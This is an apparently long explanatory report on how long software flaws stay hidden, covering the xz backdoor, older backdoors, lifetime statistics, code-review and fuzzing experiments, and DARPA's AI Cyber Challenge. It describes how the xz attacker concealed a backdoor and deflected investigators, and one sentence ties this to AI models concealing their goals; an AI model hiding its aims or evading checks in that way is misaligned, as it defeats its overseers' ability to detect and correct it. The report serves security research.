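| Debian unstable | 5.6.0 from 26 February, 5.6.1 from 27 March |
| Debian testing | 5.6.0 from 5 March |
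| Fedora 40 beta | 5.6.0, with the feature the backdoor needed switched off |
| The future Fedora 41 | 5.6.1 |
| Ubuntu 24.04, development version | 5.6.0 |

Most servers run stable versions, none of which had the backdoor. But Ubuntu 24.04 was due within a month, and its makers planned to support it for years. On the day Freund raised the alarm, Tan (2024), in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, asked Ubuntu to adopt the newer version. Przymus and Durieux think Tan was also targeting an end-of-April release of Red Hat's commercial system, but only the timing supports this.

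Luck played a part. Freund needed an unusually quiet machine, and he had turned off a processor setting that would have made the bursts shorter. Fedora 40 avoided the backdoor through a separate accident. Jones's team had also seen the Valgrind warnings and silenced them by turning off the feature that Hans Jansen had contributed, without knowing that this disabled the backdoor.

The attacker faced other obstacles besides Freund's curiosity. At least three groups ran into symptoms within two weeks of the release: Freund, the testers of Red Hat's distributions, and Jones's team. All of them accepted an innocent explanation, so having several observers was not enough to expose the backdoor. Their tests still forced Tan to publish a corrected version on 9 March.

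Routine security work may also have helped. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading the xz library automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. Systemd accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would have lost its route into OpenSSH. Freund suspects that Tan saw this coming and rushed, and that a less hurried attacker might have produced a backdoor without the delay that revealed it. Nobody can confirm this, but if Freund is right, people who knew nothing of the attack helped to expose it.

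The timing of the discovery depended heavily on luck. After a wider release, far more people would have encountered the slow logins, and someone else might well have investigated them. But by then the attacker could already have used the backdoor.

### Which checks could have caught it

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but harmless differences between archives and repositories were common. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server programs depend on. Only 10 used an archive generated automatically from the repository. For nine, the researchers could not identify where the code came from, and the rest used archives that the developers had published separately. A distribution that rejected every mismatch would have rejected much of its own software. The researchers therefore suggest generating archives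 by a public, automated process, so that anyone can see what caused each difference.

Reproducible builds are the best-known defence against this general kind of tampering. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program, so independent people can compile it and compare the results. This exposes an attacker who interferes with the compiling. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) recounts how intruders did this to the company SolarWinds. Their implant monitored for the compiler and swapped a source file while the compiler ran, so the program that customers received no longer matched the repository.

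Reproducible builds would not have exposed the xz backdoor if everyone had started from Tan's archive, because they would all have produced the same backdoored library. Lins and colleagues make this point and conclude that a reproducible build must start from the code in the repository. The method is also hard to apply. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026), a study of Java software, reports that attempts to reproduce builds still often fail.

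*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes separating the stages of a build so that the stage that compiles a library cannot access its test files. This would have kept Tan's code out of the library even if nobody had recognised it as malicious.

Another approach is to examine the compiled software. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI models could summarise the differences between the compiled library from version 5.6.0 and an earlier clean one, then judge whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 correctly judged that they were. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged the changes benign from its own summaries, but recognised the problem when it read GPT-5's. This is encouraging, though the backdoor was already famous and the models may have learned about it in training.

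In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) extend fuzzing to look for behaviour that is both new and unusual for the program being tested, but they did not test their tool on xz. Fuzzing could not have found the attacker's private key, so it could have exposed the backdoor only through a side effect.

All of these proposals were made after the attack, by people who knew exactly what to prevent. An attacker who expected these defenses would have hidden the code somewhere else.

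### The Linux attempt of 2003 and Juniper's firewalls

In November 2003 an intruder broke into a server that held a copy of the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and added two lines. They looked like a check for an invalid combination of options. But they contained one equals sign where a comparison needs two, so they made the user the administrator instead of checking whether the user was the administrator. The developers kept their main version in a separate system run by Larry McVoy's company. Within about a day, McVoy noticed that the copy contained a change that the main version did not.

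Juniper Networks sold firewalls that ran ScreenOS, a closed-source operating system. In December 2015 the company announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS. One change replaced a constant in the random number generator, so that whoever had chosen the new constant could decrypt private traffic. That change had been in released versions since 2012. Another change let anyone with a master password log in as an administrator. The password looked like a piece of debugging text, so it was easy to overlook.

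McVoy could tell that the two lines did not belong without understanding them, because the two versions of the code were supposed to be identical. The same comparison would have revealed much less about xz, because its archive and repository were not supposed to be identical. At Juniper, someone had to read the code and recognise what was wrong, and that took three years.

Other backdoors have lasted only days. Kokkonis and colleagues list altered releases of two file-transfer servers in 2010 and 2011, and a 2021 attack on PHP's repository that the developers caught before any official release. They attribute the discovery of these backdoors, and of the one in xz, to luck and manual inspection. This list, too, omits any backdoors that nobody has found, so the short survival times are not reassuring.

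It may also leave out deniable backdoors that people have found but mistaken for accidents. Lins and colleagues call deniable backdoors "bugdoors". The two lines of 2003 would have been a bugdoor if they had come through a trusted developer. In February 2024 Tan made a tiny typing error in a test for a Linux security feature, so xz always treated the feature as missing. Collin is listed as having accepted the change. Tan's first known change to any project, in 2021, replaced a function in the archiving library libarchive with a less secure one. Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* includes an account that calls this change suspicious in retrospect, but Lins and colleagues could not tell whether it was part of the plan.

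### What a concealer adds to accident

A flaw can stay hidden for a long time even if nobody is trying to hide it. Heartbleed, an accidentally omitted check, went unreported for 811 days. The xz backdoor, which caused slow logins, memory errors and crashes, lasted 34 days from the commit that introduced its hidden files. A backdoor can be easier to notice than a missing check because it adds code, which may be slow or contain bugs of its own.

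Someone who plants a flaw deliberately can make it harder to find than an accidental one by choosing its trigger and location. Anyone could set off Heartbleed, as Codenomicon's engineers did, but only the holder of a private key could set off the xz backdoor, so no amount of use or random testing would have triggered it. It could be found only through its code or its side effects. Tan also hid it in a small compression project with one tired maintainer, while security experts were watching OpenSSH.

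The biggest difference is that someone hiding a flaw can respond when people get close to finding it. Nobody was steering investigators away from the missing length check in OpenSSL. When the Valgrind warnings threatened to expose the backdoor, Tan published a supposed fix as a distraction. The next day, Tan replaced the two test files with versions that no longer caused the warnings, saying the new files would be easier to reproduce. In the request to Ubuntu, Tan then cited the end of the warnings as a reason to install 5.6.1. This kind of response also makes the case relevant to AI models that might conceal their goals.

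The time it takes to find accidental flaws is therefore a poor guide to how long planted ones will stay hidden. A clumsy backdoor may be discovered sooner than an accidental flaw with few visible effects, but a careful one could remain undetected by any test that relies on its trigger.

Scrutiny of xz after the backdoor's discovery left a separate, apparently accidental vulnerability in place. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers in the project during the final stage of the attack, and 322 people interacting with it afterwards. Collin went through almost three years of changes and confirmed the eight malicious commits. But people were looking mainly for Tan's work, and the other vulnerability, which had been in xz since a test version in 2022, remained. The developers fixed it in April 2025, according to the XZ Utils release notes.

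### What has changed since

Collin released a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May 2024, and a long-term contributor became the project's second maintainer. Arch Linux and the operating system Haiku began building xz from its repository within days of the discovery. Przymus and Durieux also report that other projects reduced their dependencies and developers wrote new tools for auditing distribution packages and checking where source archives come from. OpenSSH's developers looked for a way to make the distributions' modifications unnecessary.

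Attackers can still persuade a maintainer to share control. In April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation warned that strangers had approached JavaScript projects in a similar way. Freund advises maintainers to treat pressure to give up control as a serious warning sign.

In August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in at least 35 Linux images on Docker Hub, a public site from which developers download ready-made system images. Some came from Debian, whose developers declined to remove them, saying that they were old development builds kept as a historical record and that nobody should be running them.

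## Measurements of how long flaws survive in code

Famous flaws don't reliably show how long ordinary ones last, so researchers have used the records of large software projects to measure the lifetimes of thousands of flaws. The average lifetimes for whole projects range from about two years to more than nine, depending on the project and on what the researchers counted. Most of these figures cover only flaws that someone eventually reported, so they probably understate how long flaws last.

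### Dating a flaw from its fix

In an open source project, it is much harder to establish when a flaw entered the code than when it was fixed, which anyone can look up in the repository. Many fixes do not name the change that caused the problem, so researchers have to work backwards from the lines that the fix altered. Git, which many projects use to record their history, can show which earlier change last touched a given line. But that change may have been harmless, and a missing check, like the one behind Heartbleed, has no line to trace.

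Alexopoulos and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating averages instead of dating each flaw exactly. For each fix, they traced when the removed lines and the lines next to the added ones were written, then took a weighted average of those dates. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins developers and other researchers had already identified. An estimate for a single flaw could easily be wrong by two years, but some estimates were too long and others too short, so the average lifetime was only 117 days too long.

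They then collected 5,914 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, from 11 projects written mainly in C or C++, and obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The mean was 4.1 years and the median 3.0, so half of the flaws lasted less than three years and a minority lasted much longer. Projects differed widely, as these six show:

| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
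| Firefox, a browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic | 8.7 | 8.9 |

About three quarters of the vulnerabilities came from Chromium, Firefox and the Linux kernel, which lowers the overall mean. If each of the 11 projects counts equally, the mean is 5.3 years.

When the researchers looked at Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately, they found no statistically significant difference in how long different types of flaw last. Some types had seemed to last longer because they were more common in projects where flaws of every kind last longer.

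### OpenBSD, encryption libraries and a private collection

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter dated flaws by hand in OpenBSD, which they chose because its developers had long put security first. They followed the vulnerabilities that people reported in the seven and a half years after the May 1998 release. Of the 140 they counted, 87 were already in that release, and the median lifetime of those 87 was at least 2.6 years. The true median must be higher, because the study measured lifetimes from 1998 even for older code, and because some of the original flaws were probably still undiscovered when it ended.

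*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) examined 201 vulnerabilities in three encryption libraries. The median time from the release of the first vulnerable version to the release of the fix was 4.18 years. The median was 1.65 years for GnuTLS and 12.43 for Mozilla's NSS. For OpenSSL it was 4.1 years, well below the 6.9 that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for the same library. Part of the gap may come from counting from release, since OpenSSL releases a major version only every two to three years and new code can wait a long time before users receive it. The two teams also used different methods and selected their flaws differently, so a figure for any one project could easily be off by a couple of years.

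RAND studied more than 200 zero-days from a private group that finds vulnerabilities and builds working attacks from them. About 40% were still not public, according to Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power*. RAND measured the time from when the group found a flaw to when the flaw became public, which averaged 6.9 years. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years and a quarter took more than 9.5 years. Each flaw had also been in the code for some time before the group found it, so the full detection latency was longer.

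RAND's sample is small and unusual. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out in *Taking Stock* that only about 127 of the flaws had accurate dates, and all of these flaws came from one supplier. Logan Brown, who ran another company that sells zero-days, gave a very different estimate in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. In his experience, flaws survived closer to one year on average and three years at most.

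### 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes" tag naming the change that introduced it. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) collected every such tag since 2005, a total of 125,183 records. The bugs lasted a mean of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years, but 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. The oldest, a buffer overflow in ethtool, the kernel's code for configuring network hardware, lasted 20.7 years.

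Most of these records are better described as bugs, though Qu often calls them vulnerabilities. Developers use the tag for any kind of mistake, including ones that only cause a compiler warning or a failed build. Only 158 of the records carry a CVE number. This understates the number of vulnerabilities, since Alexopoulos and colleagues matched 1,473 kernel vulnerabilities to their fixes with the help of other databases. Even so, nobody has shown that an attacker could use more than a small fraction of the 125,183 recorded bugs. Qu also notes that some may be theoretical, because a developer fixed a possible problem without seeing it happen.

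One of the oldest bugs shows how a flaw can survive heavy use. In August 2006 a developer removed a line from the kernel's firewall code to fix a different bug. Without that line, the kernel sometimes counted the same use of an object twice, so it never released that object's memory. The developer who fixed the resulting bug in August 2025 could reproduce it by running one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes, which apparently nobody had done in the 19 years since it was introduced.

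Race conditions, which show up only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average in Qu's data, the longest of any type. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that they lasted longest among kernel vulnerabilities, averaging 5.2 years, but the differences between types in that study could have been due to chance. Qu sorted bugs by keywords in the developers' messages, and more than half fit no category. Race conditions would plausibly stay hidden longer, since a tester can run the right code with the right input and still not see the problem, but neither study establishes that they do.

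### How many flaws would outlast ten years

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, as they would if every remaining flaw had the same chance of being discovered each year, regardless of its age. If the mean lifetime is m years, the share of flaws still undiscovered after t years is e^(−t/m).

With a mean of four years, the share left after ten years is e^(−10/4), or about 8%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

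| | Mean of 4 years | Mean of 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Time until half the flaws are found | 2.8 years | 4.9 years |
| Share left after 10 years | 8% | 24% |
| Share left after 18 years | 1% | 8% |

If a program started with 1,000 flaws that lasted four years on average, about 82 would remain after ten years and 11 after 18. In this model, the program becomes safer because it contains fewer flaws, but the remaining ones are just as hard to find as before. A flaw that has survived for ten years will still last another four on average.

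The calculation relies on three assumptions that are not quite true: all flaws are equally easy to find, people search equally hard every year, and every flaw stays in the code until someone finds it. The exponential curve fits the combined data well up to about 11.5 years and acceptably up to about 14, so the 18-year figures go beyond what the data support.

The exponential model also fits some projects badly. OpenSSL's flaws lasted about seven years on average, so the model predicts that half should be gone in 4.9 years, but the measured median was 6.9. Ozment and Schechter could not fit an exponential model to OpenBSD at all. Qu's kernel bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, so fewer than 1% should outlast ten years, but 4.2% did. Differences in how hard bugs are to find could explain this excess, because people would fix the easy ones quickly and the hard ones would remain. A model based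 only on the average lifetime would then underestimate the share of very old flaws.

### What the lifetime figures leave out

The most serious bias is that researchers can measure only the flaws that someone has found. Suppose developers introduced a large batch of flaws ten years ago, and the true mean lifetime is ten years. By now people would have found 63% of them, and those would have lasted 4.2 years on average, less than half the true mean. Even if discovery were far slower, the measured mean would not rise above five years, because nobody can observe a lifetime longer than ten years in a ten-year-old batch. The true averages could therefore be much longer than the published ones.

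Vulnerability lifetimes depend on the age of the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the average lifetime of fixed vulnerabilities with the average age of all lines in four projects, and found that the two were correlated. Chrome's average lifetime is low partly because the browser first came out in 2008. The vulnerable lines were younger than the rest of the code, which the researchers take as a sign that searching for vulnerabilities does some good.

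The figures also depend on how hard people look and how carefully they keep records. After Heartbleed, OpenBSD's developers made their own version of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL. Blessing and colleagues checked 59 vulnerabilities later found in OpenSSL and found that LibreSSL had escaped only 15 of them by removing code. The other 44 affected LibreSSL too, but the US vulnerability database listed just six for it. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them, so a year with fewer fixes may mean that fewer people were working on the problem.

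A short average lifetime also doesn't mean that code is safe. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, compared 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD with 1,630 in Firefox. Vulnerabilities had shorter lifetimes in Firefox, perhaps because more developers work on it, but Firefox had almost ten times as many per line of code.

### Whether discovery is getting faster

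Qu concludes that kernel developers are finding bugs faster. None of the known bugs introduced in 2010 were found within a year, compared with 31% for 2014, 54% for 2018 and 69% for 2022. She credits better fuzzers, tools that detect memory errors, better static analysis and more reviewers.

The 2010 figure is almost certainly an artefact, because developers must have fixed some of that year's bugs within a year. They probably seldom used the tag then, so only bugs that survived until tagging became common entered the data. Qu's dataset has 1,033 bugs for 2010 and 11,334 for 2018, which fits this explanation. The same problem may affect the 2014 figure to a lesser degree.

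The rise from 54% to 69% is more credible, but part of it also comes from the method. A bug from 2022 cannot yet have a ten-year lifetime, so Qu compares the share found within one year, but only among bugs found so far. By January 2026, people had had more than seven years to find the slow bugs of 2018 and less than four to find those of 2022. If discovery had not sped up, with a constant rate and a mean of 2.1 years to find a bug, the share would still have risen from about 39% to 47%, roughly half of the rise Qu observed. A fairer comparison would include, for every year, only bugs found within, say, three years of their introduction. The kernel's developers have probably become faster at finding bugs, but by less than Qu's figures suggest.

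Grouping the same kind of data by the year of the fix gives the opposite impression. The bugs that kernel developers fixed in 2025 had lasted 2.8 years on average, compared with 2.1 in the full record. Alexopoulos and colleagues likewise found that the average lifetime of fixed vulnerabilities grew by 43 days per year. They thought developers were probably adding flaws about as fast as they removed them, while the code as a whole grew older. If developers were instead introducing fewer flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, the shape of the distribution of lifetimes should have changed over time, and it did not.

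The researchers also looked for an effect of fuzzing. Much better fuzzers, which are especially good at finding memory errors, came into wide use around 2016. The researchers expected the average lifetime of memory flaws to rise for a while, as the fuzzers turned up old ones, and then to fall. They found no noticeable difference in the trend between memory flaws and other vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel from 2011 to 2020.

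Fuzzing is still useful. One fuzzer, syzkaller, had found more than 3,000 kernel bugs that developers then fixed. Most never received a CVE number, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release, so the data leave out many of the bugs that fuzzers found fastest. Fuzzers also keep finding old flaws as people learn to use them on new parts of a program. A researcher reported one batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019. Two of the five oldest vulnerabilities in the hand-checked sample, both more than 13 years old, were USB flaws that syzkaller found. Testers may say they have fuzzed a piece of code when they have reached only part of it.

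### Rediscovery and the flaws that remain

Lifetimes alone are not enough to estimate how many flaws are left, but researchers can also check whether reports become less frequent. Of the 87 flaws reported in OpenBSD's original code, about half as many were reported in the second half of the study as in the first. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted acceptably implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. But they had no measure of how hard people were searching. If interest in the old code had faded, the model would have underestimated how many flaws were left.

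Other data gave less reason for optimism. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and reported that the number of residual flaws (flaws present at a given time and discovered later) was falling. This count tends to fall towards the end of any study because people have had less time to discover the flaws in the latest versions.

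Researchers can also estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered from how often separate searches find the same ones. A small overlap suggests that many remain. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws in a program and a second team, working separately, finds 40, of which 5 are the same. The second team found 10% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 10% of all the flaws in the program, the total was about 400. The teams have found 85 between them, so about 315 remain.

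RAND found that outsiders had discovered less than 1% of a given stock of zero-days after ninety days and only about 5.7% after a year, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Lawfare adds that RAND measured how often zero-days became public. The data would therefore miss any flaw that a second group found and kept secret.

Herr and colleagues counted vulnerabilities that at least two separate parties had reported to the developers. They included only flaws with the two highest severity ratings, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity flaws.

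| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The researchers had to revise an earlier version of the study because some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The remaining errors probably make the rates too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, and projects do not always record a second report. OpenSSL's records, for example, credit only one of Heartbleed's finders.

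The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. RAND compared one skilled group's private finds with what became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any case in which two parties reported the same flaw. A group that builds attacks may also prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Difficulty seems to matter, since Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding vulnerabilities, recorded duplicates for 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those in the next severity category.

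The timing of the duplicates suggests that discoveries are not independent. In Chrome, a second party reported 6.9% of the flaws within a month of the first report. If people found all of Chrome's flaws at that rate, the mean lifetime would be about 14 months, but the measured mean for Chromium is about 25 months. A flaw that one person has just found seems easier to find than an average flaw, perhaps because several people have turned to the same part of the program or started using the same new tool. Two parties found Heartbleed within twelve days of each other, which fits this pattern.

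The calculation with two teams gives too low a total if people tend to find the same easy flaws, because their findings then overlap more than they would by chance. It gives too high a total if they search different parts of the program or have only a few weeks to report duplicates. The low rediscovery rates in both studies therefore suggest that many flaws remained undiscovered, but not how many. Both studies were also done before large numbers of people began running the same AI tools on the same code, which could make rediscovery much more common.

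### Raymond's claim and the evidence

Raymond claimed that enough people will quickly find almost every problem. This is partly right for ordinary bugs in the Linux kernel, his main example. Of the bugs in Qu's record, 57% were found within a year.

The 885 kernel vulnerabilities whose origins developers had traced lasted a mean of 3.6 years, compared with 2.1 years for Qu's bugs. Both groups of flaws were in the same program, with the same users and the same public source code, so a shortage of people with access to the code cannot explain the difference. The difference fits the idea that daily use exposes ordinary bugs but rarely sets off a vulnerability. The comparison is imperfect because the two samples cover different years. Also, flaws that developers fix before a release often receive no CVE number, which raises the average for vulnerabilities, so the real difference may be smaller.

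The number of users does not predict lifetimes well either. OpenSSL and PHP are among the world's most widely used programs, and their vulnerabilities lasted seven to eight years on average. Within the kernel, bugs lasted 1.4 years in the graphics code and 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN, a type of network used in cars and factories. Qu thinks the graphics code benefits from dedicated fuzzing, while few people test the CAN drivers.

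Her follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), reports that 117 developers, each with at least 100 fixes, made about 30% of the fixes between 2020 and 2024. The bugs they fixed had lasted 1.1 years on average, but this is weak evidence of special skill, because Qu included only people whose average was well below the norm. She also found that bugs lasted 0.88 years when the original author fixed them and 2.59 years when someone else did. Developers may be better at spotting their own mistakes, or they may be more likely to fix a bug while they are still working on the code. Either way, much of the checking depends on a small number of people who know the code well, rather than on the large crowd that Raymond described.

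His claim that people find almost every problem quickly is therefore wrong for vulnerabilities. A weaker claim, that flaws are found sooner when more people look for them, is plausible and fits the differences between projects. But the projects also differ in age, money and tools, and none of these studies isolates the effect of having more reviewers. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to know in advance which flaws a program contained and vary the number of people looking for them.

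## Experiments with flaws planted in programs

Records of real software show which flaws people found but not how many they missed. Researchers can count the misses by planting flaws in a program, or choosing one whose flaws they already know, and then asking people or tools to search it. In these experiments, experienced programmers and well-made tools missed many of the known flaws. Planted flaws are often easier to find than natural ones, so the results may not apply directly to natural flaws.

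### Reviewers and known flaws

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review Anchor CMS, a small program for running websites with seven known vulnerabilities in its code, some of them planted. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, so reviewers may differ partly in how readily they report a suspicion.

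*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an experiment in which 146 participants reviewed code that accepted outside data without checking that it was safe, a well-known kind of flaw. Most were professional developers, and 105 had at least three years' experience. Those who missed the flaw were warned about it and looked again. The warning helped many of them, but 60 of the 146 participants (41%) still could not find the flaw. Participants did much better when the code made a familiar kind of attack easy to see.

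*Less is More* (2022) tested how instructions affected 150 participants' code reviews. Those asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability as those given ordinary review instructions. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve results further, even when its items matched the flaws in the code.

Many reviewers, then, can recognise a flaw but are not looking for one. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners. Most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review. This may help explain how Heartbleed passed its review.

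The 41% figure also gives a rough idea of how much Raymond's many eyeballs would help. If each warned reviewer has a 41% chance of missing a flaw, two will both miss it about 17% of the time, and five will all miss it about 1% of the time. A handful of reviewers who know that something is wrong should therefore usually be enough to find a flaw this simple. But real reviewers seldom have such a warning. If only one in ten unwarned reviewers would notice the flaw, five would all miss it 59% of the time, and it would take 22 to bring that down to 10%. The participants were reviewing unfamiliar code for a study, so developers working on their own project might do better.

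Warning reviewers about planted flaws changes what an experiment measures, and this problem led to a scandal in 2021. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota claimed that an outsider could slip vulnerabilities into open source software through "hypocrite commits", changes that look helpful but introduce a flaw. In August 2020, members of the university sent such changes to Linux kernel developers under false identities, according to a report that Machek (2021) quotes. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explain that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. Critics objected that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, and kernel developers had to re-review the university's past contributions. The security conference IEEE S&P (2021) had accepted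 the paper, but Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew it and called their study design inappropriate. The trial involved only a few changes, so it could not have shown how often reviewers miss planted flaws in general.

### Bugs inserted to test automatic tools

Experiments on bug-finding tools raise no question of consent and can use thousands of flaws. NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* explains that, without inserted bugs, the number a tool finds doesn't show how many it missed. In *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues described a way to insert bugs automatically. LAVA runs a program on a sample input and tracks what happens to each byte of the input. It looks for bytes that hardly affect the program's behaviour, then adds code that corrupts memory if those bytes have a particular value. It then checks that an input with that value crashes the program.

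In an early trial, a fuzzer and a second automatic tool found fewer than 2% of about 2,000 inserted flaws, according to Code42's *Fuzzing for known vulnerabilities with Road0Day & LAVA*. Later tools did far better. In *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023), a fuzzer called Finch found 2,229 bugs in one program within 24 hours, more than the 2,136 that LAVA's standard test set lists for it. But in a 24-hour test on ordinary programs, Finch and one other fuzzer each found one previously unknown bug, and the rest found none.

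Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) investigated this gap in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* by running eight fuzzers on 20 test programs. The runs lasted up to 28 days and used more than 83 years of processor time. The fuzzers found 3,421 different bugs. Some of the programs also contained natural vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, and the fuzzers found none of these 50 vulnerabilities.

The locations of the bugs probably explain this. LAVA normally inserts a bug somewhere that its sample input reaches, so planted bugs tend to lie close to the code that most inputs run through. The natural bugs lay further away, probably because people have had years to find and fix flaws in heavily used code, and those that remain are more likely to be in places that few inputs reach.

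A simple trick could also expose many planted bugs. These bugs were triggered only when four bytes of the input matched a fixed value, which a random guess would match once in about 4.3 billion attempts. In the 24-hour tests, AFL, a popular fuzzer, found 15 of 861 bugs. It found 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in the compiled program, which included most of the trigger values.

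Real bugs avoid some of these problems. *Magma* (2020) reintroduced 118 bugs that developers had already fixed into newer versions of seven widely used programs and libraries. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh and Herrera, 2026) stresses the difference between reaching a bug and triggering it. For example, any heartbeat request reached Heartbleed's faulty line, but only one that misstated its length triggered the flaw. Testers often measure a fuzzer by how much of the code it runs, but Hazimeh and Herrera warn that running more code does not necessarily mean finding more bugs.

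Magma's bugs are still not a fair sample of undiscovered bugs, because somebody has already found each of them. Bundt and colleagues point out that such collections may favour tools similar to those that found the bugs.

### Why the next flaw costs so much more

If a fuzzer misses a flaw, its operator can run it on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that adding machines greatly speeds up finding the same flaws but helps very little in finding new ones.

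Their explanation starts from the chance p that a random input sets off a particular flaw. After n inputs, the chance that the fuzzer has found the flaw is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the average wait is 1/p inputs. Twice as many machines try twice as many inputs per minute, which halves the wait for every flaw. But some flaws are millions of times rarer than others. Suppose that a program has four flaws, each a hundred times rarer than the one before, and that each machine tries 1,000 inputs per second:

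| Inputs that set off the flaw | Average wait with 1 machine | Average wait with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 100 million | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 10 billion | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 1 in a trillion | 32 years | 116 days |

With 100 machines, any given flaw turns up 100 times sooner than with one. But in a week, someone could expect to find two of the four flaws with one machine, three with 100 machines and all four with 10,000, so each further flaw takes 100 times as many machines. The number rises this steeply because some of the flaws are much rarer than others.

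Böhme and Falk tested the idea on almost 300 open source programs, using more than four years of processor time. In a set of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, a single machine needed 5 hours and 40 minutes to find what 512 machines would find in under a minute. But the number of new vulnerabilities rose only by a constant amount each time the number of machines was multiplied by the same factor. The researchers estimated the results for multiple machines by dividing the times from single-machine runs. This assumes that the machines lose no time coordinating, so real searches would take longer.

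They also give an example based on Google, which was fuzzing its own software and open source projects on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose that Google stops finding new bugs, rents 100 times as many machines for a month, and finds and fixes five more critical ones. An attacker with the same fuzzer and another 100 times as many machines, 250 million in all, should find at most five others in a month. A defender who has fuzzed thoroughly is therefore fairly safe from an attacker with the same tool and a similar budget. But a better tool may find the remaining flaws with little computing. AFL found 640 more planted bugs when it used its list of constants, with no extra machines.

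### The AI Cyber Challenge

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are one such new tool. DARPA, a US defence research agency, tested them in a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other standard tools. The systems searched real open source projects for planted flaws for about 143 hours, with no human help. To earn points for finding a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, such as by crashing, so an oracle confirmed every find that earned points.

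Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports these as 77% and 61% of 70 flaws. Elsewhere, DARPA gives 86% and 68%, which fits a total of 63, probably because the organisers did not score some of the challenges. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. Each successful task in the final cost about $152 on average. A task could be finding a flaw, patching it, judging a report or linking these together.

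Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran a standard fuzzer on the 63 scored flaws, for up to six hours at a time, to see how much the AI had added:

| | Programs in C | Programs in Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| The standard fuzzer could find | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the competing systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

More than half of the flaws could be found without AI. The other 22 are good evidence that language models can do things a fuzzer cannot. For example, the models built valid PDF files and compressed inputs, which random changes almost never produce. But in 15 of the 22 cases, the organisers had told the systems which recent change to examine, a hint that someone searching for an old flaw like Shellshock would not have.

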